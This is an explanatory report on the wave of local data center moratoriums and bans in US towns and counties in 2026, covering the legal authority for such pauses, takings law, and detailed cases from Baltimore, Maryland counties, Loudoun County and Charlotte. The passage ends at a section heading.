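# Local data center moratoriums across US towns and counties in May 2026

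## What a local data center moratorium is, and what gives a town the power to pass one

In May 2026, dozens of US cities, townships and counties paused or banned new data centers, or took the first steps towards doing so. States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026), published at the end of that month, linked the votes to residents' worries about rising electricity prices and environmental harm. Baltimore's council, for instance, voted on May 11 to halt large data centers for a year while the city studied their effects. Most of the measures were temporary. By August, according to E&E News' *Coming to a county near you*, local moratoriums were spreading nationwide, and officials had mostly designed them to allow time to write development standards. Whether a town may pass even a temporary moratorium depends on its state and on how carefully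 the council acts.

### The buildings, and the zoning codes that let them in

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, along with cooling equipment and backup generators. Developers and utilities state its size in megawatts (MW), the power it can draw at any one moment. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Food & Water Watch's *Baltimore City Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group, described the Baltimore measure as covering data centers that use 10 MW or more "annually", but megawatts measure the rate of energy use, not a yearly total. A 10 MW facility running at full power for a year uses 87,600 megawatt-hours of energy.

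AI has made data centers much larger. Training and running AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, which draw a lot of power and exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a working paper that surveys moratorium law in all fifty states, puts a single large building at 250,000 square feet or more, drawing 200 to 400 watts per square foot. At 250,000 square feet, that is 50 to 100 MW, and developers usually want several buildings. "Hyperscale" generally means 100 MW and up, although the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* uses the word for any data center with at least 5,000 servers, a much lower threshold. One proposal in Troup County, Georgia, covered 513 acres and needed nearly 600 MW. A finished hyperscale facility may employ only 50 to 150 people.

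Most local zoning codes were not written with data centers in mind. A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Some uses need a discretionary vote. Others are by-right, meaning that staff approve any project that meets the written standards and the council has no say. A data center is not quite a warehouse, an office or a light factory, and many codes have no entry for it. Bommarito found that this gap was the reason councils gave most often for a moratorium.

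Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, shows what can happen when a zoning code has no separate category for data centers. For about 25 years the county treated them much like office buildings, so a company could build one wherever offices were allowed. Residents mostly accepted this at first. By 2022, according to the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*, companies had begun to build on parcels they had bought years earlier, many in office and research parks near homes, and they did not have to consult the neighbors. The board of supervisors ended by-right approval on March 18, 2025. New projects now need a special exception, which McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* describes as a legislative process with staff review and public hearings before both the planning commission and the board.

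### What counts as a moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for one kind of development while a government writes rules for it. Under Bommarito's legal definition, the restriction must be temporary, accompany an active planning process, and respond to a concern the government has identified. A measure that lacks one of these elements is not a moratorium and is usually less likely to survive in court.

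A ban has no end date. It permanently prohibits a land use, and a council has to pass it through the full procedure for amending the zoning code. A pause can lead to one. Groton, Connecticut, halted data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later prohibited those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group that favors such limits. (The ban was permanent, but it left alone some buildings that the pause had caught.)

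Loudoun's 2025 vote was a zoning amendment that changed who decides on applications and how, but developers could still apply. Neighboring Prince William County took the same approach in September 2026, as Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

A town can also impose a moratorium unofficially when its staff leave applications unprocessed, which lawyers call a de facto moratorium. It is hard to defend because the town has held no hearing and written down no reasons. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court held that one municipality's refusal to grant a developer sewer capacity amounted to an illegal moratorium.

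### Two ways to write one

Local land-use rules are all based on the police power, a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. States delegate parts of this authority to local governments. A town can use it to pass a moratorium in two ways.

A council passes an interim zoning ordinance under the state's zoning law. The ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the list of permitted uses, or freezes the zoning map so that nobody can get land rezoned for one. Like any other zoning change, it requires planning commission review, published notice, a public hearing and a vote.

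A police-power ordinance regulates data center construction as a matter of public welfare, without amending the zoning code. It is quicker to pass but easier to overturn, because a judge who concludes that the council was really regulating land use can void the ordinance for skipping the zoning procedure.

A moratorium's validity can also depend on the type of document used to adopt it. Courts in several states hold that only an ordinance can suspend an ordinance. South Carolina's Court of Appeals applied that rule in *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993) when it struck down a halt on building permits that a council had adopted by simple motion. Georgia's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems* (2001) that a truly temporary moratorium is not final legislative action, so Georgia counties can and do pass theirs by resolution. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the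 council passed a law in July 2026 to replace a pause that the county executive had imposed by executive order, and The Banner reported that the law would probably be harder for developers to challenge.

### Home rule and Dillon's Rule

None of this helps a town whose state never gave it the power. American states answer that question under two opposing doctrines.

Under Dillon's Rule, which Iowa judge John Forrest Dillon set out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those essential to its own purposes. Judges resolve reasonable doubts about a power against the local government. Under home rule, a town may act unless the state has forbidden it. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, and many mix the two, typically giving cities home rule and applying Dillon's Rule to townships or counties.

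Virginia applies Dillon's Rule strictly. In 1974 Fairfax County stopped accepting site plans and preliminary subdivision plats. The Supreme Court of Virginia voided the freeze the next year in *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne*, finding no express or implied authority for it in the zoning statutes. Greene County instead used an interim zoning ordinance that put the whole county in a single district. The court struck that down as arbitrary in *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals* (1977) because it bore no relation to the eight-district code the county later adopted.

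Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion by interpreting a statute. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), it held that the state's Municipalities Planning Code does not authorize a municipality to halt development while it revises its zoning. A township can still refuse a permit where public facilities are inadequate.

Compare the states where pauses are common. Bommarito's inventory, which mixes some proposals in with enacted measures, had 35 entries for Ohio, 34 for Michigan and 24 for Georgia by April 2026. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) cited a later count, from Georgia Tech, of almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone. The legal basis differs in each state:

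- **Ohio.** The state constitution grants municipalities "all powers of local self-government". Townships have narrower powers, which come from statute.
- **Michigan.** Cities and villages have constitutional home rule. Townships do not, and rely on a section of the state's Zoning Enabling Act that allows interim zoning ordinances.
- **Georgia.** No statute mentions moratoriums. Local governments use the general police power and lean on the *Roswell* decision.

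Bommarito's argument that moratoriums occur where local governments have home rule seems only partly right. Michigan townships and Virginia counties both operate under Dillon's Rule, but a Michigan township can pause development because the state legislature passed a law on interim zoning. Virginia's courts have not found a similar law in that state's statutes. Developers' plans also matter, since councils rarely pause projects that nobody has proposed.

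Many local governments have passed moratoriums, but it is not certain that all of them are lawful. No Ohio appellate court has ruled directly on whether a moratorium is valid. No Michigan appellate court has upheld one longer than six months, while the median length of the measures Bommarito analyzed across all states is a year. At least thirteen states, including North Carolina, have removed some of the doubt with statutes that authorize local moratoriums and set terms for them. West Virginia, by contrast, barred its localities in 2025 from restricting data centers that the state has certified.

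### Virginia's boards pause anyway

Bommarito wrote in April 2026 that strict Dillon's Rule states like Virginia had seen no moratorium activity, but this was out of date by that summer. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), from the law firm Venable, reports that Front Royal adopted a moratorium in June. Chesapeake voted to delay its review of applications for eight months and Suffolk stopped taking new ones, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). But Stafford County officials told the county's board in June that no moratorium was possible, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications*.

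Loudoun County's supervisors passed a moratorium on data centers and electrical substations on November 17, although the county attorney, Leo Rogers, had told them on July 22 that moratoriums are not legal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances. As an example of an exception, he cited Virginia Beach's delay of building permits during a water crisis. He added that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve without a board vote.

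Loudoun County's pause on data center applications ends in September 2027. The board backdated its start to September 15, 2026, so it officially lasts twelve months but runs only ten from the vote, according to the Russian trade-press account *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (ServerNews, 2026). This explains why *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) and *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) give different lengths. The board approved the pause 7–1, with one abstention. The county had 33 active applications for data centers and substations, and its 2027 budget relied on data centers for $1.3 billion, or 40 percent of all revenue. At the meeting, a representative of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned of lawsuits.

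*Horne* would be the obvious precedent against the county in any such suit. In August, Prince William County supervisor Kenny Boddye asked state leaders to give localities explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers, which suggests that they did not clearly have it already (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*). The rule that Virginia localities cannot pass moratoriums is best read as a prediction of how the state's courts would rule, and several boards have decided to risk an adverse ruling.

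### The constitutional test

A moratorium that state law allows can still be challenged under the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has long read this to cover regulation that goes too far. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Court held that governments must pay even for a temporary taking. After that ruling, planners had reason to worry that a pause depriving an owner of all use of the land for a year might count as a one-year taking.

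The Supreme Court answered most of that in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency halted development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months, under two consecutive moratoriums, while it drew up a land-use plan. More than 2,000 property owners sued. Their strongest precedent was *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), under which a regulation that permanently eliminates all economic use of land is automatically a taking.

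The Court declined, 6–3, to extend that rule to temporary pauses. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a court cannot treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that lost all its value, because the owner still has the years after the pause. He also reasoned that paying compensation for every temporary restriction would make routine government prohibitively expensive or push officials into hasty decisions.

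So a challenge to a moratorium goes to the general balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The judge weighs three things, none of them decisive alone:

1. The economic impact on the owner, measured on the whole property over its whole life.
2. How far the regulation upsets expectations that the owner had backed with investment. This is strongest for someone who bought in reliance on the existing zoning, paid for engineering and permitting, or already held preliminary approvals.
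3. The character of the government's action. A pause on a whole category of building looks like planning, and a pause that catches a single project looks like a vendetta.

Owners seldom win under this test, and a short pause is hard to challenge because the delay comes nowhere near wiping out the property's value. As a rough example, a landowner who could sell for $10 million today and who discounts future money at 8 percent a year would lose about $740,000 in today's terms, or 7 percent, if the sale slipped by 12 months. With a 32-month delay, the owner would lose about 19 percent.

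A moratorium's length still matters, because the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that pauses of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". It also noted that the outcome might have been different without evidence that the agency had acted diligently and in good faith. Towns supply that evidence by writing findings when they adopt the moratorium and then by doing the study the pause was meant to allow. The findings state what is wrong with the current rules and why a pause is necessary, and judges treat them as the main proof of purpose. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), Minnesota's Supreme Court required that a moratorium be in good faith and of limited duration, and that the town proceed promptly with its study and adopt the resulting rules without delay.

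Many towns draft their moratoriums carelessly. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, 64 percent state an intention to study the matter, but 59 percent never define the use they prohibit and 77 percent contain no exemptions. DeKalb County, Georgia, began with a 100-day pause in July 2025 and kept extending it, to June 2026. Repeated extensions like these increase the constitutional risk.

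### Vested projects, and how moratoriums fail in court

A vested project has advanced far enough in permitting that new rules cannot legally stop it. The point at which a project vests varies by state. In Georgia, filing an application before the moratorium may be enough, while North Carolina's statute protects outstanding building permits and special-use applications that the government has already accepted.

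When Loudoun County ended by-right approval in 2025, it exempted 23 data centers that were in development but not yet built. Two supervisors later tried to require the new hearings for those projects too. The board wanted to avoid lawsuits, so it delayed the vote and asked the county attorney to review the idea, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

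In North Carolina, the developer ECO TIP West is suing over a Chatham County moratorium, arguing that it already had a vested right to build a planned 750 MW data center. It says it spent more than $11 million on the project in reliance on an earlier county zoning permit that confirmed the data center as a by-right use. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this case and two others. In Texas, a developer sued Hill County, arguing that counties there generally lack zoning power, and the county rescinded its moratorium. In California, an emergency moratorium requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and a developer argues that Imperial County showed only community opposition. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified its moratorium.

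In all three cases, the main arguments that WilmerHale reports come from state law. This fits the broader record, in which courts void moratoriums because the locality had no authority, used the wrong instrument, gave defective notice or skipped a hearing. According to Bommarito, procedural defects are the most common basis. Courts also void moratoriums for missing findings, a study that never starts or open-ended renewal. In *Schafer v. City of New Orleans* (1984), a federal appeals court warned that a "temporary" label without substance is "but a ruse".

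### An example: a developer sues over a 12-month pause

Suppose a developer pays $10 million for 200 acres in an Ohio city where the zoning allows data processing by right, and spends another $1 million on engineering. Before the developer files an application, the city council holds a properly advertised hearing and passes an ordinance that pauses all data centers of 20 MW or more for 12 months. The council notes in the ordinance that the code has no noise or water standards for such buildings. It hires a consultant to draft some, and the developer sues.

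The city would very likely win. The judge would first consider whether it had the authority to pass the moratorium. The city has home rule, so the developer would have to find a state law that forbids the pause, and it probably cannot. (In Virginia, the developer might well win at this point.) The moratorium's form and procedure look sound, and with no application on file, the project has most likely not vested. On the takings claim, *Lucas* does not apply because the land will be usable again in a year, so the judge would apply the *Penn Central* test. The economic loss is about 7 percent of the land's value, by the earlier calculation. The developer's best argument is that it expected to be able to build because it bought the land in reliance on by-right zoning, but it never held a permit. The pause also covers every large data center in the city.

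Slightly different facts could change that. If the developer had held a zoning permit when the council voted, as ECO TIP West says it did, it would have a vested-rights claim and might never need to argue about takings. If the council had approved a rival's campus in the spring and passed the pause a week after this developer applied, the developer could bring an equal protection claim that the city had singled it out for no rational reason, a theory the Supreme Court recognized in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). If the city reached the twelfth month with no report or draft rules and was considering extending the pause for another year, it would struggle to show the diligence that helped the Tahoe agency win.

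## Baltimore and the Maryland counties

Baltimore wrote its pause as a temporary zoning change. On March 23, 2026, City Council President Zeke Cohen introduced Bill 26-0158 to make a data center "a prohibited use Citywide", according to the meeting agenda in tldrgov's *Baltimore City Council* (2026). Part of the ordinance would expire automatically. A companion resolution summoned five city departments to a hearing on the effects of data centers and how to zone them, and invited the state's utility regulator and its consumer advocate.

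The bill defined a data center as a facility "or a portion of a facility" for remote storage, processing and distribution of data that "is capable of using 10 megawatts or more of electricity" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Trying to get in front of an issue that's dogged him*). The threshold applies to the power a facility could draw, so an owner cannot avoid it by promising to use less. Because the definition includes portions of a facility, an owner also cannot avoid it by putting a large data hall inside an office block.

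Johns Hopkins University is building a Data Science and AI Institute beside its Baltimore campus, with 500,000 square feet of offices, labs and classrooms, and neighbors feared that it would one day become a data center. Hopkins has repeatedly denied this, and Cohen made its representatives do so again at a hearing in December 2025. A second Hopkins project, a 25,000-square-foot expansion of its Bayview facility, is a computing center. *Johns Hopkins gets $9 million for new data center* (Overs and Longo de Freitas, 2026) reported on May 8 that the university got approval for the expansion while the council was still debating the pause. At the 200 to 400 watts per square foot that Bommarito gives for large data centers, the expansion would draw 5 to 10 MW, so it would probably fall under the threshold anyway.

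The Community Law Center, a nonprofit that supports the Hopkins neighbors, backed Cohen's bill but saw little value in another year of study. Its lawyers had been working with Councilwoman Odette Ramos since December on permanent rules. Their draft allowed data centers only in industrial and office-industrial zones and required the city's zoning board to approve each one. It also regulated small data centers (up to 1 MW) attached to other uses. Cohen would not take a position on the draft and said he wanted to start with a pause.

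The council's land use committee heard the bill on May 7. Some officials worried that it would cover unrelated projects, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*. The committee kept the 10 MW threshold, CBS News' *Baltimore moves closer to pausing data center construction in the city* reported. Govly's *City Council Hearing* (2026), a short summary of the meeting, lists two amendments the committee favored: an expiry date after one year and a 30-day delay before the pause began, so that agencies would have time to plan enforcement.

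The full council passed the bill on May 11. A statement from the NAACP (2026) two days later reads as though Mayor Brandon Scott had already signed it, but he signed it in June as part of a package of 29 bills, according to WCBM's *Mayor Scott signed 29 bills this week* (2026). The Baltimore Sun reported the signing on June 23. If the final text kept the 30-day delay, the pause took effect in the second half of July 2026 and will expire a year later.

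The ordinance also requires a nine-month study of how new data centers would affect the grid, ratepayers, the economy, the environment and public health, according to Food & Water Watch. Counting from the June signing, the study would be due in March 2027.

The council did not wait for them. *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill* (CBS News, 2026) reported that by September it was considering a bill that would require each data center to get a conditional use permit, with a health equity assessment as part of the application. This sounds close to what the Community Law Center had wanted in March, but by then some residents wanted no data centers at all. *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026) quoted one critic who compared the bill to letting in only "the right vampires". *What we learned this week about Baltimore's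 plans for data centers* (Opilo, 2026) reported that the council was still weighing the rules on September 25. It would be odd to use the pause to pass them before the study is finished.

### Baltimore Peninsula and the cost of power lines

Cohen connected the bill to an argument over a power line for Baltimore Peninsula, a waterfront redevelopment in the south of the city. He does not seem to have aimed the bill at any pending application.

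Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the local utility, halted a planned transmission project for the area in March, and Cohen cited the halt when he introduced his bill, Pryce reported in *Baltimore considers data center freeze as residents face surging BGE bills*. A utility normally recovers the cost of a new line from all its customers through regulated rates, so households can end up helping to pay for a line that mainly serves one building or that leads to a building that never opens. BGE said it would require big users to pay for the grid upgrades they need and to provide financial assurances, according to Particle News' *Baltimore Council President Seeks One-Year Pause on Large Data Centers*.

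Cohen wanted that to be a rule, not just a utility's promise. The city cannot write such a rule alone because the state's Public Service Commission sets BGE's rates. This is partly why The Banner described the pause as a way to give state lawmakers and regulators more time. The Maryland General Assembly bill *Certificates of Public Convenience and Necessity and Construction of Data Centers* proposed to prohibit data centers in certain Baltimore development districts and to require the commission's approval for more transmission lines.

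A city pause could do even less about the electricity bills residents were already getting. Those bills had risen partly because data center growth across a 13-state grid had made power capacity more expensive. The grid monitor estimated that this growth had added more than $23.1 billion to the cost of three capacity auctions, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs*.

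### Montgomery County uses two instruments

Montgomery County, the state's most populous, started with zoning and added a moratorium later. Its code classified data centers as cable communications systems, so a company could put one anywhere in the county, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Six-Month Data Center Development Moratorium* (2026). On January 20, 2026, the Montgomery County Council (2026) took up ZTA 26-01, a zoning text amendment that would give data centers their own category.

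The draft confined data centers to industrial zones, with case-by-case review. It required 100 percent clean energy, larger setbacks and cooling systems that do not use drinking water. It would also have applied to projects already planned but without a building permit. County planners thought only one or two sites could fit a hyperscale center, according to MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026).

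While the council worked on the amendment, its members disagreed about how long to stop issuing permits. Evan Glass proposed six months. On May 12, Will Jawando introduced a bill he had proposed with Kristin Mink to bar the county from issuing building permits for data centers for two years, according to MoCo Monitor's *Two-Year Data Center Building Permit Moratorium Introduced* (2026). The council scheduled a hearing on the bill for June 16, but on June 12 County Executive Marc Elrich issued an executive order that paused data center development for six months. People were worried at the time about a possible facility in Dickerson, in the county's rural northwest.

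A council committee settled on 18 months as a compromise. On July 28 the full council passed the zoning amendment and the moratorium, Expedited Bill 19-26. MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months* reports that the amendment passed first. The vote was unanimous, and the pause would end around the turn of 2028.

Both measures depend on a new definition, which The Banner quoted from the bill. It covers a building "or group of buildings" with an aggregate monthly electricity demand of at least 25 MW. ("Monthly" presumably refers to how utilities measure peak demand for billing.) Because the demand is aggregate, a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting a campus into several 20 MW buildings. The county calls these facilities hyperscale, although the word usually means 100 MW or more. Its threshold is two and a half times Baltimore's, so a single 20 MW data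 center would be paused in the city but not in Montgomery.

In a July 15 update, the Montgomery County Council (2026) said it had told staff to limit the zoning amendment to defining hyperscale data centers and prohibiting them in every zone. A later amendment would address the harder questions about energy, water and siting, with this one as a "bridge".

The moratorium and the amendment also stop a project at different points. The moratorium keeps the county from issuing permits until a fixed date. If the council had passed nothing else, the old code would then have applied again, and the county would have gone back to treating data centers as cable systems. The amendment removes that risk by changing which uses are allowed on the land. S&P Global (2026) described the prohibition as temporary, and the council plainly means to replace it, but it gives the county some protection if the permanent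 rules are late. Neighboring Howard County addressed the same loophole with one sentence in its moratorium bill, under which data centers "shall not be considered under any other approved use" during the pause (Howard County Council).

### Prince George's County pauses twice, and Harford bans

Prince George's County paused data centers before most of its neighbors. In the fall of 2025, amid opposition to a proposed hyperscale data center at the former Landover Mall, it imposed a six-month moratorium and created a task force of officials, environmental advocates, unions and industry representatives. In July 2026 the county adopted a second, two-year pause, which Spotlight PA (2026) called the longest in the state. The council is using it to draft laws on where and how companies may build.

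Two years is well beyond the length at which the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested judges might scrutinize a moratorium more closely. If accused of stalling, the county can reasonably reply that the second pause grew out of the task force's work.

Harford County chose a permanent ban over a moratorium. In April 2026 a rumor spread that a developer was considering a golf course there for a data center campus. Two neighbors, Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau, founded a group called Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford to fight it. Council members proposed a moratorium so they could write "guardrails", and in May County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed a permanent ban instead. The council passed the ban unanimously on June 9 as an emergency bill, which would take effect as soon as Cassilly signed it, according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*.

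Cassilly thought Harford County did not need a moratorium to give it time for study. Nachman (2026) reported in *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* that county staff had already studied the matter and concluded that Harford did not have the electrical capacity for hyperscale centers. Cassilly said it would be "grossly irresponsible" to allow them without enough power to run them, and predicted that other counties would end up with bans too.

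### Thirteen counties by August

None had by August 10, but thirteen of Maryland's 23 counties had temporary moratoriums by then, according to Nachman, including two that had voted the week before. The counties acted individually partly because the state had not acted. HB120, a bill for a statewide moratorium, never left committee in the 2026 session. The Maryland Tech Council (2026), which represents technology companies, welcomed that outcome.

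In February, Baltimore County, which surrounds the city but has its own government, paused permits until the end of 2026, and Carroll County passed a similar measure the same month. Bansil (2026) reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* that the county's council extended its pause by a year on September 22. The pause now runs until the end of 2027. Howard County's council passed its moratorium before Harford's June vote. Howard stopped accepting new plans but exempted revisions to development plans it had already approved.

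Frederick County's pause followed a longer dispute. In 2021 developers bought 2,100 acres in the south of the county for a hyperscale campus called Quantum Frederick. In December 2025 the county council voted to confine data centers to about 2,600 acres around it. Companies could previously have built on roughly 5,000 acres of industrial land, but the new zone was still 1,000 acres larger than the planning commission had recommended. Organizers gathered more than 20,000 signatures for a referendum, data center companies challenged the petition in court, and on June 30, 2026, the Maryland Supreme Court kept the question off the ballot. The next day County Executive Jessica Fitzwater signed an order pausing new permits and approvals until the end of the year.

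Her order did not affect projects that already had approval, and she said the county had no mechanism for revoking approvals. The pause therefore does not apply to the work already approved at Quantum Frederick, which was most of what people had been arguing about.

Anne Arundel County followed on September 21 with a unanimous vote for a 15-month moratorium. The council chose this over an outright ban and exempted expansions of existing sites, such as a 109,455-square-foot data center in Severn (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*).

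### The case against pausing

Maryland's business groups mostly argued about how long the pauses should last. When Baltimore County debated its moratorium in February, the Tech Council, trade organizations and labor unions asked for a shorter one, saying a long freeze would drive away jobs and tax revenue. Security Land & Development Co., for example, which had a site in the county, told the council through its lawyer that it was close to a deal with a data center operator. Councilman Izzy Patoka's amendment to end the pause on August 30 failed 5–2, The Banner reported.

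Their economic argument comes largely from Virginia. An August 2025 analysis for the Maryland Tech Council credited data centers there with supporting nearly 80,000 jobs and, as of 2022, generating over $1 billion in state and local taxes, according to Streetcar Suburbs News. The council also pointed out that Maryland ranked 40th in five-year job growth and expected a $3 billion budget deficit by fiscal 2030. By August 2026 it was calling residents' concerns "misunderstood or vastly overstated" and warning that counties might lose "a generational economic opportunity".

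Frederick council member Brad Young saw data centers as a way to fund schools while easing the burden on residential taxpayers. He wanted to keep them in one area, regulate them strictly and tax "the heck out of them". He opposed Fitzwater's pause because the county had already taken public input and agreed on its rules. In Harford, Cassilly also started from the premise that the county had already done the necessary work, but reached the opposite conclusion.

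The revenue argument for data centers is stronger than the jobs argument. Counts of jobs "supported" usually include construction crews and suppliers, and a finished hyperscale center needs few staff. Revenue depends on how much a county is willing to host. Howard County collected about $552,000 from data centers in the 2025 tax year, according to The Banner, while Loudoun County's 2027 budget relied on them for $1.3 billion. A Maryland county would need something like Loudoun's concentration of buildings to get anywhere near that figure, and many residents are trying to prevent that.

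Supporters of the pauses also argued that delay is easier to undo than construction. Jawando said that "once it's built and all these things are in place, you can't go back". That seems right, but a developer who signs a deal in another state during the pause may not return.

Some opponents of data centers dislike the moratoriums for a different reason. Cornell and Taylor Frazier McCollum, an activist in Prince George's County, told Nachman that a pause just gives a county a chance to let data centers in later. This is a fair reading, since most of these councils say they are using the time to write rules for data centers. Angie McCarthy, who chairs a coalition of 62 environmental and community groups, suggested strict environmental rules and heavy taxes once the pauses end, with a permanent ban if a county and its residents cannot agree on terms.

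### The state's study

Frederick and several other counties said they were waiting for a state study of data centers. Legislators ordered the study in 2025 and overrode Governor Wes Moore's veto in a special session that December, according to News From The States' *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland*. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) required the environment department, the state energy administration and the University of Maryland's business school to assess the likely environmental, energy and economic effects of data centers. Legislative staff were to combine their work into one report for the governor and the General Assembly by September 1, 2026.

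Because of the veto, the counties lost time. Legislators passed the study in the regular session of 2025 but did not override Moore until December 16, which left the agencies less than nine months before the deadline. Several counties had imposed pauses by then. Baltimore County's extension and Anne Arundel's 15-month pause both came three weeks after the deadline, so neither council thought it was ready to start approving data centers, whether or not the agencies had finished on time. Moore signed an executive order on data centers that same week. *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) reports that he did not call for a statewide pause.

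## Charlotte and Durham, North Carolina

North Carolina authorizes local moratoriums by statute, so Charlotte, the state's largest city, knew it could pause data centers, while Virginia's counties were unsure whether they could. Charlotte worked in public through the requirements of the statute, N.C.G.S. 160D-107, which specifies what a council must put in writing, which projects it must exempt, and what it must show before it can extend a moratorium.

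In April 2026, Charlotte Mayor Vi Lyles broke a tied council vote by voting against taking up a moratorium, saying that she wanted research first, according to Government Technology. Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* reported that companies could build data centers by right in eight of the city's zoning districts, some of them next to homes. But the project that had upset people most needed the council's approval, because American Tower, a telecommunications company, wanted to rezone land near the Reedy Creek Nature Preserve in east Charlotte for a small data center.

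On May 11, Charlotte's city council decided to pursue a 150-day data center moratorium. It could not vote on one that night because state law requires two weeks' notice of a public hearing for any moratorium longer than 60 days. Most speakers at the May 26 hearing supported the pause. A committee reviewed the plan on June 1, and the full council unanimously adopted it on June 8, to last until November 5. It was believed to be the first citywide moratorium on development in Charlotte's modern history (Fahey, 2026, *Data center pause highlights growth debate*).

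### The four statements

A North Carolina moratorium must include four written statements. Slides that the City of Charlotte (2026) prepared for the June 1 meeting set out what the city planned to write for each:

1. The council must describe the problem, name the alternatives to a moratorium that it considered and explain why they were inadequate. Charlotte cited concerns about the environment, energy and water, and the growth in size from its existing data centers to those under construction. It also cited its own limited legal authority under a 2024 state law.
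2. The council must list the approvals it is pausing and explain how pausing them will help. Charlotte would stop accepting, processing and approving applications for new "telecommunications and data storage facilities", its zoning code's term for data centers, while it researched their effects.
3. The council must set an end date and justify the length. Charlotte chose November 5, or the day it adopted specific standards if that came sooner. It said that this would allow time for research and for consulting residents.
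4. The council must say what it will do during the pause, and when. Charlotte promised independent research by an environmental consultant, a working group drawn from several city departments, and public consultation on the results.

The first statement is the weakest because the slides list no alternatives that the city considered, although the statute requires the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. If someone sues, the local government must show that it followed the procedure. A developer was already suing Chatham County over the same omission.

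The fourth statement matters most later, because the city must show what it has done if it wants more time. Charlotte divided the 150 days in half, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Staff would study the effects of data centers and other cities' rules until August 22, then propose code changes, with a hearing and a vote by November 5. The schedule was optimistic because the city had not yet chosen its consultant or task force.

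Charlotte set no size threshold. Its code defines a data center by function, as a building that houses computer systems and that only employees enter, so the pause could have applied to a hospital's server building. Staff therefore exempted facilities that mainly support the internal operations of a business, institution or government. Baltimore's 10 MW threshold serves much the same purpose.

### Three exempt projects and one paused

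The June 1 slides also listed every data center in the city's pipeline and what the moratorium would do to it.

| Project | Status | Building size | Expected capacity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREP Powerhouse | Exempt | 1,250,100 sq ft | 300–500 MW | Council approved its conditional zoning plan in 2023 |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | Exempt | 2,340,000 sq ft, plus 224,000 of offices | 400 MW | Council approved its conditional zoning plan in 2025 |
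| Digital Uptown | Exempt | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW | By-right project already in permitting |
| American Tower | Paused | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW | Rezoning still pending |

The exempt projects add up to 712–912 MW. The moratorium paused 3 MW, less than half a percent of the total.

Charlotte had no real choice about this because the statute protects any project with a valid building permit, a complete application for a development approval, or an approved site-specific plan. It also protects a developer who has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. A city can override these protections only if it has factual evidence of an imminent threat to public health or safety. Council member Victoria Watlington defended the principle, saying that developers spend millions relying on the city's word that they can build.

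The Charlotte City Council could have refused both hyperscale projects because they needed rezoning, but it approved them in 2023 and 2025. City staff thought one data center under construction near University Place, apparently AREP's, might use 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026).

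American Tower also needed a rezoning. The council could have stopped that project by voting against it, without a moratorium, so the pause gave the city almost no new power over the only pending project it applied to. It did close the by-right route in those eight districts to developers who had not applied yet, though their number is unknown. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig also confirmed on June 1 that anyone who submitted a full set of construction plans before the start date would be exempt, according to Montes Lara (2026), in *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*. The required notice gave developers who were nearly ready four weeks to file.

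### Why Charlotte cannot simply tighten its zoning

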